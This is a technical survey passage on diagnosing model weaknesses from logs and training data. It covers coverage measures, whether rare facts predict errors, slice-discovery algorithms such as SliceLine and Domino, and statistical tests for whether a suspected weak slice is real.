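UMAP is good at keeping neighbours together but poor at preserving density, which the next step tries to measure. It rescales distances around each point, so crowded regions spread out and sparse ones contract. It also usually places a new sentence near its closest training sentences, however far away they are in the full space. A request unlike anything in the training data can therefore land in a crowded area of the map and look well covered.

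A small sample can also make a topic seem missing from the training data when it isn't. Robertson and colleagues worked with a sample of the translation team's training data, and translation models usually train on millions of sentence pairs. Suppose a corpus of ten million sentences includes 100 about a certain illness. A random sample of 47,000 sentences would contain none of them about 62% of the time. A team that finds a promising topic can easily check for this by searching the full training data for its keywords.

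Even an accurate familiarity score would show only that a sentence is unusual, not that it is hard to translate. A parcel notification may be rare in the training data and still be easy to translate. The sentence about two nurses sharing the men's 100m record is about ordinary subjects, yet most of the systems that translated it got it wrong. Robertson and colleagues say it is unclear whether sentences with similar meanings are similarly difficult for a model. One practitioner suggested also looking for weak spots by sentence length. The search could also use slang, spelling mistakes and dialect, which an embedding trained on meaning may barely capture.

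Robertson and colleagues did not test whether the model performs worse on the topics. They proposed having professional translators evaluate them, which would be the best check. Most translation teams already have the data for an easier one. They could set aside some sentence pairs before training, score how familiar each is relative to the remaining pairs, and see whether the model translates the less familiar ones worse. This would not cover subjects missing from the training data altogether, but if familiarity were unrelated to translation quality even on these pairs, a team would have little reason to trust the score on its logs.

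### Whether rarity predicts error

Most of the evidence on rarity comes from arithmetic and factual questions, because researchers can count how often a number or a fact appears in a public training set. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on thousands of arithmetic problems, each preceded by two worked examples. Accuracy on multiplication was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most frequent tenth than when it was in the least frequent tenth. For addition, the difference was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared on the order of millions of times in the training data. Some of the difference could be due to frequent numbers like 10 being easy to multiply, but that would not explain why accuracy on 24 and 23 differed by more than 20 points.

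Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. On a second set of questions, human annotators who were given the relevant text did best on those with the fewest such documents, which suggests that the rare questions were not simply harder, at least for people.

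Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained one model on a public collection of web text and another on the same collection after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, because both models did badly on them.

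The most useful result for mining logs may be that counting only the subject or only the answer didn't predict accuracy when the two appeared together fewer than five times. A training set can contain plenty about Dante and Florence without connecting them. Angler's map has the same weakness as these separate counts, because it measures whether the training data contains similar sentences, not whether it contains the particular fact or phrase the model needs.

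More recent work mostly confirms the pattern. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested small models whose entire initial training set, about 97 million documents, is public. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. The smallest models showed no such effect, but they answered under 2% of questions correctly, which left little room for one. Giving the larger models a passage containing the answer made frequency matter less and raised the best model's accuracy on real search queries from about 25% to 50%. Thin coverage should therefore do less harm in an assistant that looks things up before answering.

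Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ),

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The two variables together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in the number of works raised quality by about 0.08. That is a modest effect, although the topics ranged from fewer than 50 works to millions. The count is also only a stand-in for training frequency, and a topic with more literature gives a model more real references to choose from.

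How well rarity predicts weakness depends on the model. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts, but they differed noticeably on rare ones. A list of gaps in the training data may therefore be a good list of weaknesses for one model and a poor one for its successor. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that it forgot some facts that appeared over a thousand times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

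In stronger models, the problem with rare facts seems to be recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name. To test recall, they asked about the fact in different wordings and from both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Rare facts were only a few points less likely than popular ones to be stored, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Rarity still predicted errors, but the training data usually contained the fact, so adding more data about it might not be the best fix.

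The evidence for translation is thinner and mixed. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that models translated better when phrases from the test appeared more often in their training data. But larger models also produced more phrase pairs that had never appeared there, which suggests that they had learned from relevant text how to translate more generally, rather than copying phrases from it. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* tested rarity more directly, using human scores from the 2024 WMT evaluation. It found almost no correlation (−0.040) between the rarity of a text's words and how well systems translated it.

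The two results are compatible, because a text can combine common words in uncommon ways, as in "The fever burns you out." The 2024 test texts also came from a few broad domains, so they may have included little of the specialist language that users send. But a team has no strong grounds for assuming that a model translates unfamiliar topics badly.

### Other ways to measure coverage

A simple alternative to the map is to measure distances in the full embedding space. For each logged sentence, a program records the distance to the fifth or tenth closest training sentence. In the three-sentence example, the nearest training sentence to (4,4) is 5 units away, and the nearest to (0,0) is 0 units away. This method avoids UMAP's distortions and the problem at the edge of the grid, and existing software can search millions of embeddings quickly. However, it still depends on an embedding that may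 ignore whatever makes a sentence hard to translate.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell logged sentences from training sentences. If it learns from equal numbers of each and its probabilities are accurate, then

frequency in the logs / frequency in the training data = *s* / (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the probability it gives that a sentence came from the logs. A sentence with *s* = 0.9 belongs to a kind that is nine times as common in the logs.

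Unlike the familiarity score, this ratio accounts for how often people ask about a topic. Suppose two topics each make up 0.01% of the training data, but one makes up 0.01% of the logs and the other 1%. Their familiarity scores could be identical, but the ratio is 1 for the first topic and 100 for the second. The classifier also shows whether there is a gap worth investigating. If it does no better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on, it has found no difference between the logs and the training data.

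The main risk is that the classifier will rely on differences that don't matter. Logged messages may lack capital letters, start with "hi" or contain the blanks that privacy software leaves in place of names. A team should remove these differences where it can and read the highest-scoring sentences before drawing conclusions about subjects.

Phrase counts can detect unusual combinations of common words. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes one such tool, the ∞-gram model. It predicts the next word by finding the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the corpus and using what followed it there. If only short runs match, the wording is unusual. For translation, a team would ideally count how often a source phrase appears alongside its translation, since a phrase can be common in English but never appear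 with a Chinese equivalent.

Exact matches can overstate coverage. A search for "Paris", for example, would also return text about a song of that name. Gu and colleagues found the answer to 73.9% of one set of questions somewhere in the documents they retrieved, but a language model judged that only 66.2% of those questions had a document that really answered them. Counting also takes a lot of computation. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a 128-processor machine to label the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text.

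Teams that filter their training data can also search the text they discarded. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) searched such text for little-known facts to test leading models on. A translation team could similarly use its discarded text to find subjects or styles that its filters had made scarce, such as informal messages that looked like low-quality writing.

### Predicting difficulty from the source text

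The methods above use coverage as a stand-in for difficulty, but a model can also learn to predict difficulty directly. Sentinel-src takes only the source text and estimates the score that human judges would give its translation. It was trained on source texts from past WMT evaluations, paired with the scores that judges gave to translations of those texts.

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* compared it with other methods on the 2024 WMT data. For each translation system and target language, the researchers ranked the source texts twice, once by predicted difficulty and once by the scores humans gave that system's translations. They used Kendall's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed, then averaged the correlations over systems and languages. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the approximate share of text pairs that a method puts in the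 right order, ignoring ties.

| Method | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 | 59% |
| Translating with four other models and scoring the results automatically | 0.177 | 59% |
| Text length | 0.121 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.080 | 54% |
| Random guess | 0.003 | 50% |
| Word rarity | −0.040 | 48% |

No method that gives each text a single score could achieve much higher correlations than these. Even the true average of each text's human scores, over all systems and languages, reached only 0.224. Much of the variation in the scores evidently comes from the system, the target language, or noise in the human scoring. Sentinel-src can therefore help a team find generally difficult requests, but it can't show where a particular model is unusually weak. To find those weaknesses, the team needs the model's own outputs or its training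 data.

All of the methods tested also favoured long texts. The correlation between length and predicted difficulty was 0.66 for Sentinel-src, compared with 0.22 between length and actual difficulty. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) reports that a model trained to write texts that Sentinel-src rates as difficult tended to produce single, very long sentences from early in training. Models trained against COMET, a metric that scores actual translations, did not. A team can limit this bias by ranking each request only against others of similar length. That should help the team find short but difficult sentences such as "City get a nice easy draw at home", one of those that Sentinel-src rated hardest.

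In 2025, the WMT organisers picked harder documents using a newer version of the model, Sentinel-src-25. Kocmi and colleagues averaged its scores over the paragraphs of each document. For speech, they dropped 90% of the clips at this stage, then checked the rest by hand and kept about a third. The manual check matters because garbled text is hard to translate regardless of the translator's skill. Speech was the hardest domain, and literary text, which they had not filtered by difficulty, was the easiest. They suspect that speech recognition errors made the speech hard, so this is not good evidence that the filter worked. The task description from WMT (2026) does not mention difficulty sampling. It proposes making the task more demanding with extra instructions, such as a glossary to follow or a required level of formality.

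### When the training data is closed

Many teams build on models whose developers do not release the training data, but they can use a public text collection as a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same trivia questions in five public collections, and the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A question with few relevant documents in one collection usually had few in the others. For GPT-3, they scaled up the counts from a smaller public collection.

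But those counts came from English text and general-knowledge questions. The correlations may be much weaker for languages with little text online, or for medical records and other privately licensed material. Public text also doesn't show what a developer added in later training, which may include a lot of translation.

A team can also test the model directly. Calderon and colleagues did this without access to the training data or the models' internals. They asked for eight completions of each passage and counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. A translation team could similarly give the model the openings of published health leaflets and check whether it supplies the standard medical terms in the target language. If it does, the model has the vocabulary, but it might still fail to use it when translating an informal message.

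The same methods work with the team's own test sets in place of the training data. Measuring the distance from each logged request to the nearest test example finds subjects that people ask about but the team has never tested. This does not show that the model is weak on those subjects, only that its error rate on them is unknown. The team can do this with any model.

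## Grouping flagged examples into slices people can describe

Flags and coverage checks leave a team with thousands of messages the model may have handled badly. These are too many to address one at a time, so the team looks for groups it can name, such as "questions about fever". Researchers call the automated search for such groups slice discovery.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the goal in two parts. The group's average loss must exceed the overall average by a chosen margin ε:

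average loss in the group > average loss overall + ε

The group should also be coherent enough for a person to interpret. Loss is any number that measures how wrong an answer is. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. The fever messages in the opening example have a 40% error rate, compared with 5.35% overall, so they would pass if the required margin above the overall rate were anything up to 34 points.

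The first condition, a high error rate, is easy to meet on its own. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a random handful of misclassified images meets it, even though the images have nothing else in common. They also describe a model that classifies 90% of "zebras with people" correctly. A method that returned only the other 10% would suggest that the model always fails on such pictures. A slice should therefore include every example that fits its description, including those the model classified correctly.

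For the same reason, a team should group its flagged messages together with unflagged ones. If 30% of traffic is about travel, about 30% of randomly scattered errors will be too, and a large travel group will appear among the flagged messages even if the model is no worse at travel than at anything else. When only 8% of flags are right, as in the earlier example of a rare fault, the groups will mostly show which messages confuse the grader. Someone should therefore review the flags before grouping them, or at least check a sample from each group afterward.

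### Searching recorded attributes

Some examples come with recorded attributes. For a translation request, these might be the target language, the length, the app that sent it and whether it contains a number. A program can calculate the error rate for every value of every attribute, then for every combination of two, and so on.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) introduced an early tool of this kind, Slice Finder, in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. Slice Finder keeps a slice if the model's loss on it is significantly higher than on the remaining data and the effect size is large enough. The effect size is the difference in average loss divided by the typical spread of individual losses. Slice Finder lists slices with fewer conditions first and, when the number of conditions is equal, larger slices first. It does not report narrower slices within a slice that already qualifies.

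Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that this last rule can hide the slices with the worst errors. Their method gives every slice a score instead:

score = α × (average loss in slice / average loss overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* / slice size − 1)

Here *n* is the number of examples, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on error relative to size. The whole dataset scores zero, and SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero. The table applies the formula to Chung and colleagues' figures for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The data covers about 30,000 people, and the average loss is 0.35.

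| Slice | Size | Average loss | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Professional occupation | 4,000 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | −0.51 | 0.22 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | −3.13 | −0.15 |

At 0.95, the value used in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, only men qualify. At 0.99, men drop to fourth place. People with doctorates have the highest loss but never qualify because there are too few of them. Slice Finder, with a minimum effect size of 0.2, would list men, then people with master's degrees, then people with doctorates, if all three differences were significant.

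The choice of α therefore largely decides what a team finds, so the team should try several values. The algorithm's listed default, 0.5, can't work, because a slice would need to contain more errors than the whole dataset to score above zero. The fever messages, at 1% of traffic, would score 1.2 with α at 0.95 and −4.1 with α at 0.9. SliceLine also sets a minimum slice size, which was 1% of the data in the experiments and would exclude anything rarer than the fever messages.

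The number of attribute combinations grows very quickly, but SliceLine can skip most of them because a combination cannot contain more examples, or more total loss, than any of its parts. If there are too few messages in Welsh to report, there are also too few long messages in Welsh. On a dataset of 192 million rows, SliceLine used a cluster of computers to search combinations of up to six attributes in about 42 minutes.

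The main limitation is that somebody must have recorded the right attributes. Later work tries to supply them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes how to run SliceLine on images, with attributes such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. *HiBug2* (2025) searches combinations of tags that models have attached to the images, and drops any combination with too few examples. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), Yang, Hong and colleagues have a language model label a whole dataset by any criterion the user writes, such as "the message describes a symptom". This removes the need for recorded attributes, but the user still has to think of the criterion.

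### Clustering by meaning and error together

When examples have no attribute labels, a program can cluster their embeddings instead. Ordinary clustering groups examples by subject, whether or not the model fails on them. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also takes the model's errors into account when clustering.

Domino assumes that each example belongs to one of *k* hidden slices. A slice has a size, a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of model predictions. Domino looks for the slices that make the data most probable, by maximising

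Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice *j*) × P(embedding *i* | *j*) × [P(label *i* | *j*) × P(prediction *i* | *j*)]^γ

Domino does this by alternately estimating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and recalculating each slice's properties from its probable members. If γ is zero, it ignores errors and clusters by meaning alone. The higher γ is, the more it favours slices in which the model makes the same kind of mistake.

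Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. These models learned to rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss patients who don't have one yet. In Domino's terms, the missed patients form a slice of similar images labeled "collapsed lung" but predicted "healthy".

Domino names a slice using embeddings that put images and text in the same space. It averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. For ordinary photographs, the top-ranked phrase was the right name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

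Translation has no fixed set of labels and predictions. A team could substitute a grader's verdict or the type of error, such as an omission or a wrong number, but the paper did not test this. MCSD, the method from Yu and colleagues, avoids the problem because it needs only a loss for each example. It links every example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then gives each a weight *w* between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

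Σ *w*ᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ (over linked pairs)

while the total weight stays within a set share of the data. The first sum favours examples that the model handled badly, and the second favours examples that are linked to one another. To find another slice, a team removes the first and runs the method again.

Two other methods often appear in comparisons. *The Spotlight* (2021) looks for regions of the embedding space where loss is high. By the paper's own account, the method can show that a systematic error exists but not that a model has none. PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, reduces the model's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. It ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a cluster of 50 examples with 20 errors (score 8) would rank above a cluster of 400 with 40 errors (score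 4).

### How benchmarks score these methods

A benchmark for slice discovery needs models whose weaknesses are known, so researchers usually create the weaknesses themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. To create each weakness, they made a chosen subset rare in the training data, tied its label to an irrelevant feature, or mislabeled some of its examples. In some cases they simulated predictions instead of training a model.

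The usual measure is precision at 10. For each known slice, the benchmark counts how many of the ten highest-ranked examples in each group a method found belong to that slice. The score comes from the group with the most matches, so eight matches out of ten give a score of 0.8. By this kind of test, Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Plumb and colleagues measured the discovery rate instead. On photographs, they took the groups in which at least half the images belonged to a given weakness, and counted that weakness as found if those groups together contained at least half of its images. The table shows their results beside the precision at 10 that Yu and colleagues measured on Eyuboglu's benchmark.

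| Method | Precision at 10, rare slices | Precision at 10, misleading correlations | Precision at 10, wrong labels | Discovery rate, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCSD | 61% | 47% | 61% | not tested |
| Domino | 53% | 36% | 52% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 29% | 32% | 43% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 18% | 26% | 29% | 48% |

PlaneSpot comes last on one benchmark and first on the other. Each of the three papers reports its own method as the overall winner. The measures also differ, since precision at 10 ignores how much of a weakness a method covers. The embeddings probably matter too. PlaneSpot uses the tested model's own representation, and Eyuboglu and colleagues found that such representations scored nearly 15 points lower than general-purpose embeddings on photographs.

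The photographs were much harder than the simple synthetic images Plumb and colleagues tested first, where PlaneSpot found 88% of the weaknesses. Every method also did worse when a model had more weaknesses, partly because the methods merged separate weaknesses into one group. These models had only one to three planted weaknesses. A deployed translation model surely has many more, so each of its slices is likely to mix several.

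Precision at 10 also means little without a baseline. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) tests a version of Domino on chest X-rays, using the images, the doctors' reports and technical records such as the camera angle. When the weakness came from wrong training labels, clustering the images scored 0.667, no better than the baseline of 0.672, which is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted property. When the weakness was a rare camera angle, the baseline was 0.301 and the images alone scored 0.621. The technical records alone scored 0.909 because they included the angle. The same records scored only 0.364 in the wrong-label test, where more than half of the runs that used them produced no valid slice.

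On benchmarks of this kind, a method also gets no credit for finding a real weakness that nobody planted. Yu and colleagues therefore propose measuring coherence directly, by how densely the members of a slice are linked to one another. Their method scores best on this measure, which is unsurprising because the method is designed to maximise it.

### Asking language models for the pattern

Language models can propose a failure pattern first and then look for examples that fit. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applies this approach to programs that locate objects in photographs. A language model uses general knowledge and image captions to list conditions likely to cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model judges whether each object fits a condition, and its probabilities for "yes" and "no" give a match score between 0 and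 1. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the match score rises.

The test used 21 slices that three specialists had defined from real detection errors. The comparison with HiBug2 also shows that precision at 10 is a poor guide to the length of the list a person must read.

| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision at 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Slices proposed | 102 | 3,666 |
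| Share of proposals related to a known slice | 74% | 36% |
| Share of known slices found | 90% | 71% |

The last two rows come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote GH-ESD's conditions, so they may favour GH-ESD. But Zhang and colleagues have a good explanation for the difference, which is that the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" do not show which of the two is hiding the other. Similarly, tags for "negation" and "dosage" would not show whether a message says not to take the medicine or not to exceed the dose.

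Conditions from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, and those from the captions alone scored 0.21. This suggests that a language model's guesses are a good place to start. But specialists defined the known slices, probably using much the same general knowledge. A weakness that would surprise specialists might also be missing from the model's guesses.

For language models' own failures, the most direct comparison is Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, from December 2025. They used 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with the skill it tests, and two parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions labelled by subject. A skill or subject counted as a known failure pattern if the tested model got at least one in three of its questions wrong. Four methods then had to describe the patterns without seeing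 the labels:

- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the questions that the model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- D5 asks how the wrong answers' questions differ from those that the model got right.
- IntegrAI clusters embeddings, has a language model describe each cluster and refines the description using similar examples from outside the cluster.
- Mapper graphs divide the embeddings into overlapping clusters and merge neighbours that contain many errors. GPT-4o then describes the result.

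Another model, o3-mini, rated how well the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's.

| Method | School maths, range over tested models | MMLU maths | MMLU health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 2.9–3.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| D5 | 2.4–3.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| IntegrAI | 3.0–3.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Mapper graphs | 3.0–3.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

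Direct prompting did best overall, although it is the simplest method. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions rated 4 were usually detailed enough to use, while those rated 3 often left out something important, so most of the scores are not good enough. Including the tested model's reasoning in the input helped in some cases. In others it hurt, partly because the descriptions drifted towards how many steps a problem took. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so direct prompting would probably do better today.

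The high scores on MMLU maths are weaker evidence than they look. The tested model was weak in all five maths subjects, so a method could score well by listing the subjects without identifying where the model failed. The ratings also don't penalise incorrect extra patterns. This favours direct prompting, which isn't given the questions the model got right and so can't distinguish a difficult subject from a common one. This may be why D5, which is given those questions, scored lower in six of seven comparisons.

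*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses successes in a more targeted way. It first has GPT-5.2 describe what went wrong in each failure, then embeds the description together with the question, so failures should group by kind of mistake as well as by subject. For each cluster, a language model receives a few typical failures and several from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. In the fever case, the failure "The fever burns you out" might appear next to a correct translation of "I have a fever". That would suggest that the weakness is figurative language about illness rather than questions about fever.

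ProbeLLM also writes new test questions. It alternates between exploring new subjects and making small variations on earlier questions, and it favours earlier questions whose variations have often caused failures and those it has rarely tried. It keeps only questions whose answers it can verify, so it is hard to apply to translation, where many different answers are acceptable. The grouping step would still work on failures that people have confirmed.

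Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that a description from a separate language model may have little to do with why the tested model failed. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then base the final answer on them. It switches each concept on and off and keeps the ones that change the answer most. It then clusters the wrong answers by the model's confidence in those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that, when switched, most change which cluster an example belongs to. This ties the explanation to the model's own calculation, but an ordinary translation model has no layer of named concepts to switch.

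### Enlarging a slice from a few examples

Someone reading logs often starts with three or four similar failures and needs a few hundred examples. The usual method is to embed the failures and rank every other logged message by its similarity to the closest failure. The reader keeps the messages that fit and repeats the search from the larger set. The search should also cover messages the model handled well, or the slice's error rate will be 100% by construction.

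This only works if the embedding captures the property that matters. One practitioner at Apple told Robertson and colleagues about data that recorded whether a face had a beard, but the model's failures depended on the beard's length. Suppose one bearded face in five has a long beard, and the model fails on 40% of those but 5% of the other bearded faces. The "beard" slice would have an error rate of 12%, and no search over the recorded attributes could separate the two groups. Similarity search may not separate them either, because a general-purpose embedding might place all bearded faces close together. In translation, the missing property might be how sarcastic a message is.

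If a person can put the property into words, a language model can check each message for it, as Yang and colleagues did. A match score like GH-ESD's is better for a property that comes in degrees, such as length. The description can also be reused on other data. Zhang and colleagues verified their bicycle condition on test images, then used it to find matching images in a separate training set. If nobody can describe the property, a team can train a small classifier on the messages that readers accepted and rejected. The classifier may learn a distinction that the original embedding gave little weight.

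Checking a million messages with a language model can be expensive, so a team may want to shortlist them by similarity first. But the shortlist may miss most of the slice, as embedding search did when Tchuindjo and colleagues looked for particular failures in chat logs. The team can estimate how many messages the shortlist missed by checking a random sample from outside it. If 5 of 1,000 sampled messages fit the description, the shortlist missed about 5,000 in a log of a million.

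### Which method suits which data

Searching recorded attributes is the best first step for any team that has them. It takes little effort, the results are already in words, and every slice comes with its error rate. A translation team nearly always has the language pair, the length and the list of unit tests that each message failed. Searching these may show that very short messages fail unusually often in one language, but it will not reveal a problem with figurative language about illness.

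Clustering on embeddings and errors together is better suited to images and recordings with few attributes. Published rankings of the methods conflict too much to justify relying on one. General-purpose embeddings are a reasonable default, and a team should add any recorded details to them. It should also try grouping examples by label and prediction alone, because in Eyuboglu and colleagues' own tests this did better than Domino's mixture model on slices caused by misleading correlations.

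A team with a few hundred confirmed failures in text can start by giving them to a current language model and asking for patterns. The team should also include similar messages that the model being tested handled correctly, then check each proposed pattern against the whole sample. This is probably the best option for chat assistants and translation, although no published comparison has tested it on translation logs.

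All of these methods need some measure of error for each example, so a team with only unscored logs must first have a grader or translators score a sample.

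## Testing whether a suspected slice is a real weakness

A slice produced by any of these methods is still a guess. The team may have described it wrongly. If the model fails on figurative language about illness but the team labels the slice "questions about fever", the team will pay for translations of plain questions about fever that the model already handles well. Even if the description is right, the high error rate may be luck. A model that gets 10% of all messages wrong will get at least three wrong in about 7% of random groups of ten, so a search through hundreds of small groups will turn up many that look weak by chance.

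In both cases the team has to collect new examples that fit the description and see whether the model does badly on those too.

### Whether the description is right

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly say where a model is weak by looking at a slice. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and assembled 60 groups of photographs covering five kinds of object. Domino and PlaneSpot, two of the clustering methods described above, supplied 20 groups each, and the other 20 were random samples of the model's errors. Fifteen students with some background in machine learning each looked at 12 groups, 20 photographs at a time, and wrote one description per group, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses, three per group.

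The researchers then used software to find photographs similar to each description and checked by hand which ones matched. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the rest.

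| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. But that test treated the hypotheses as independent, although each participant wrote twelve, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Individual verdicts are also uncertain, because with 15 photographs the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 13 points.

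Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the slice looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fit the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the two algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suspect that, because the algorithms look for errors, they can return only the failures from a group that the model mostly handles well, as in the zebra example.

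People also interpret the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A team can therefore ask several people to describe a slice separately and test every description.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers found and compared photographs. Overall, 51% of hypotheses were correct in the main analysis, compared with 37% and 68% in two alternative analyses. In all three, Domino had the highest share of correct hypotheses, followed by PlaneSpot and then random errors. One problem is that similarity search tends to find easy examples. The model recognised 88% of the hundred photographs most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. To test a slice of messages, it is therefore safer to have a person or a language model go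 through a random sample and mark every message that fits than to use the top search results.

A description can also pass a test on new data without being right. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. A language model compared about 20 pairs of answers from the two copies and described the difference. Another language model then used the description to judge which copy had written each new answer. Almost 99% of the descriptions helped it do better than chance, but only 65% identified the persona. The rest typically described a related but less specific trait.

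"Questions about fever" could pass in the same way if many of the fever messages happened to be figurative. Figurative messages about other ailments, such as "This headache is killing me", would help the team tell the two explanations apart.

Descriptions can also be too broad. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges test questions in a tree of skills and reports a skill as weak only if all its sufficiently large branches are also weak. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic operations, the method searches further down the tree for the weak branch. Zeng and colleagues then had a language model pick out separate test questions that matched each description. The tested models did worse on those questions than on those matching descriptions from two other methods.

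The same work describes a case where the scoring was at fault. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group of requests about communicating on sensitive subjects. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Translation graders may have similar biases, such as marking down slang in a translation of a slangy message, which is another reason to have a person check a sample of the flagged errors.

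### Why the largest gap is exaggerated

Suppose a team examines 100 slices of 50 messages each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in all of them. The average slice will contain five errors, but some will contain more by chance. The probability is about 61% that at least one slice will contain 11 or more errors, an error rate of at least 22%, even though the model is no worse on that slice than on the others.

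Even when a slice really is weak, its gap usually shrinks on fresh messages. The slice ranks at the top partly because the model does badly on it and partly because the sample happened to include more errors than usual. Fresh messages usually won't include that excess.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested 34 properties of questions about long documents, such as whether a question came with many names. On half the data, questions with one of these properties had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest. On the other half, the difference was 5 points. The p-value on the first half was 0.008, meaning that a gap this large would occur about once in 120 tests if the property had nothing to do with the errors. With 34 properties tested, the expected number with a p-value this low by luck is 34/120, or about 0.28.

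The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all *L* slices from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which

p-value at rank *r* ≤ *q* × *r* / *L*,

then keeps the first *r* slices. Here *q* is the share of false findings that the team will tolerate on average. With ten slices and *q* = 0.10, a slice that passes alone needs a p-value of 0.01 or less, but if five slices pass together, the fifth needs only 0.05. The count *L* must include every slice the team tested, including those it dropped because they looked fine.

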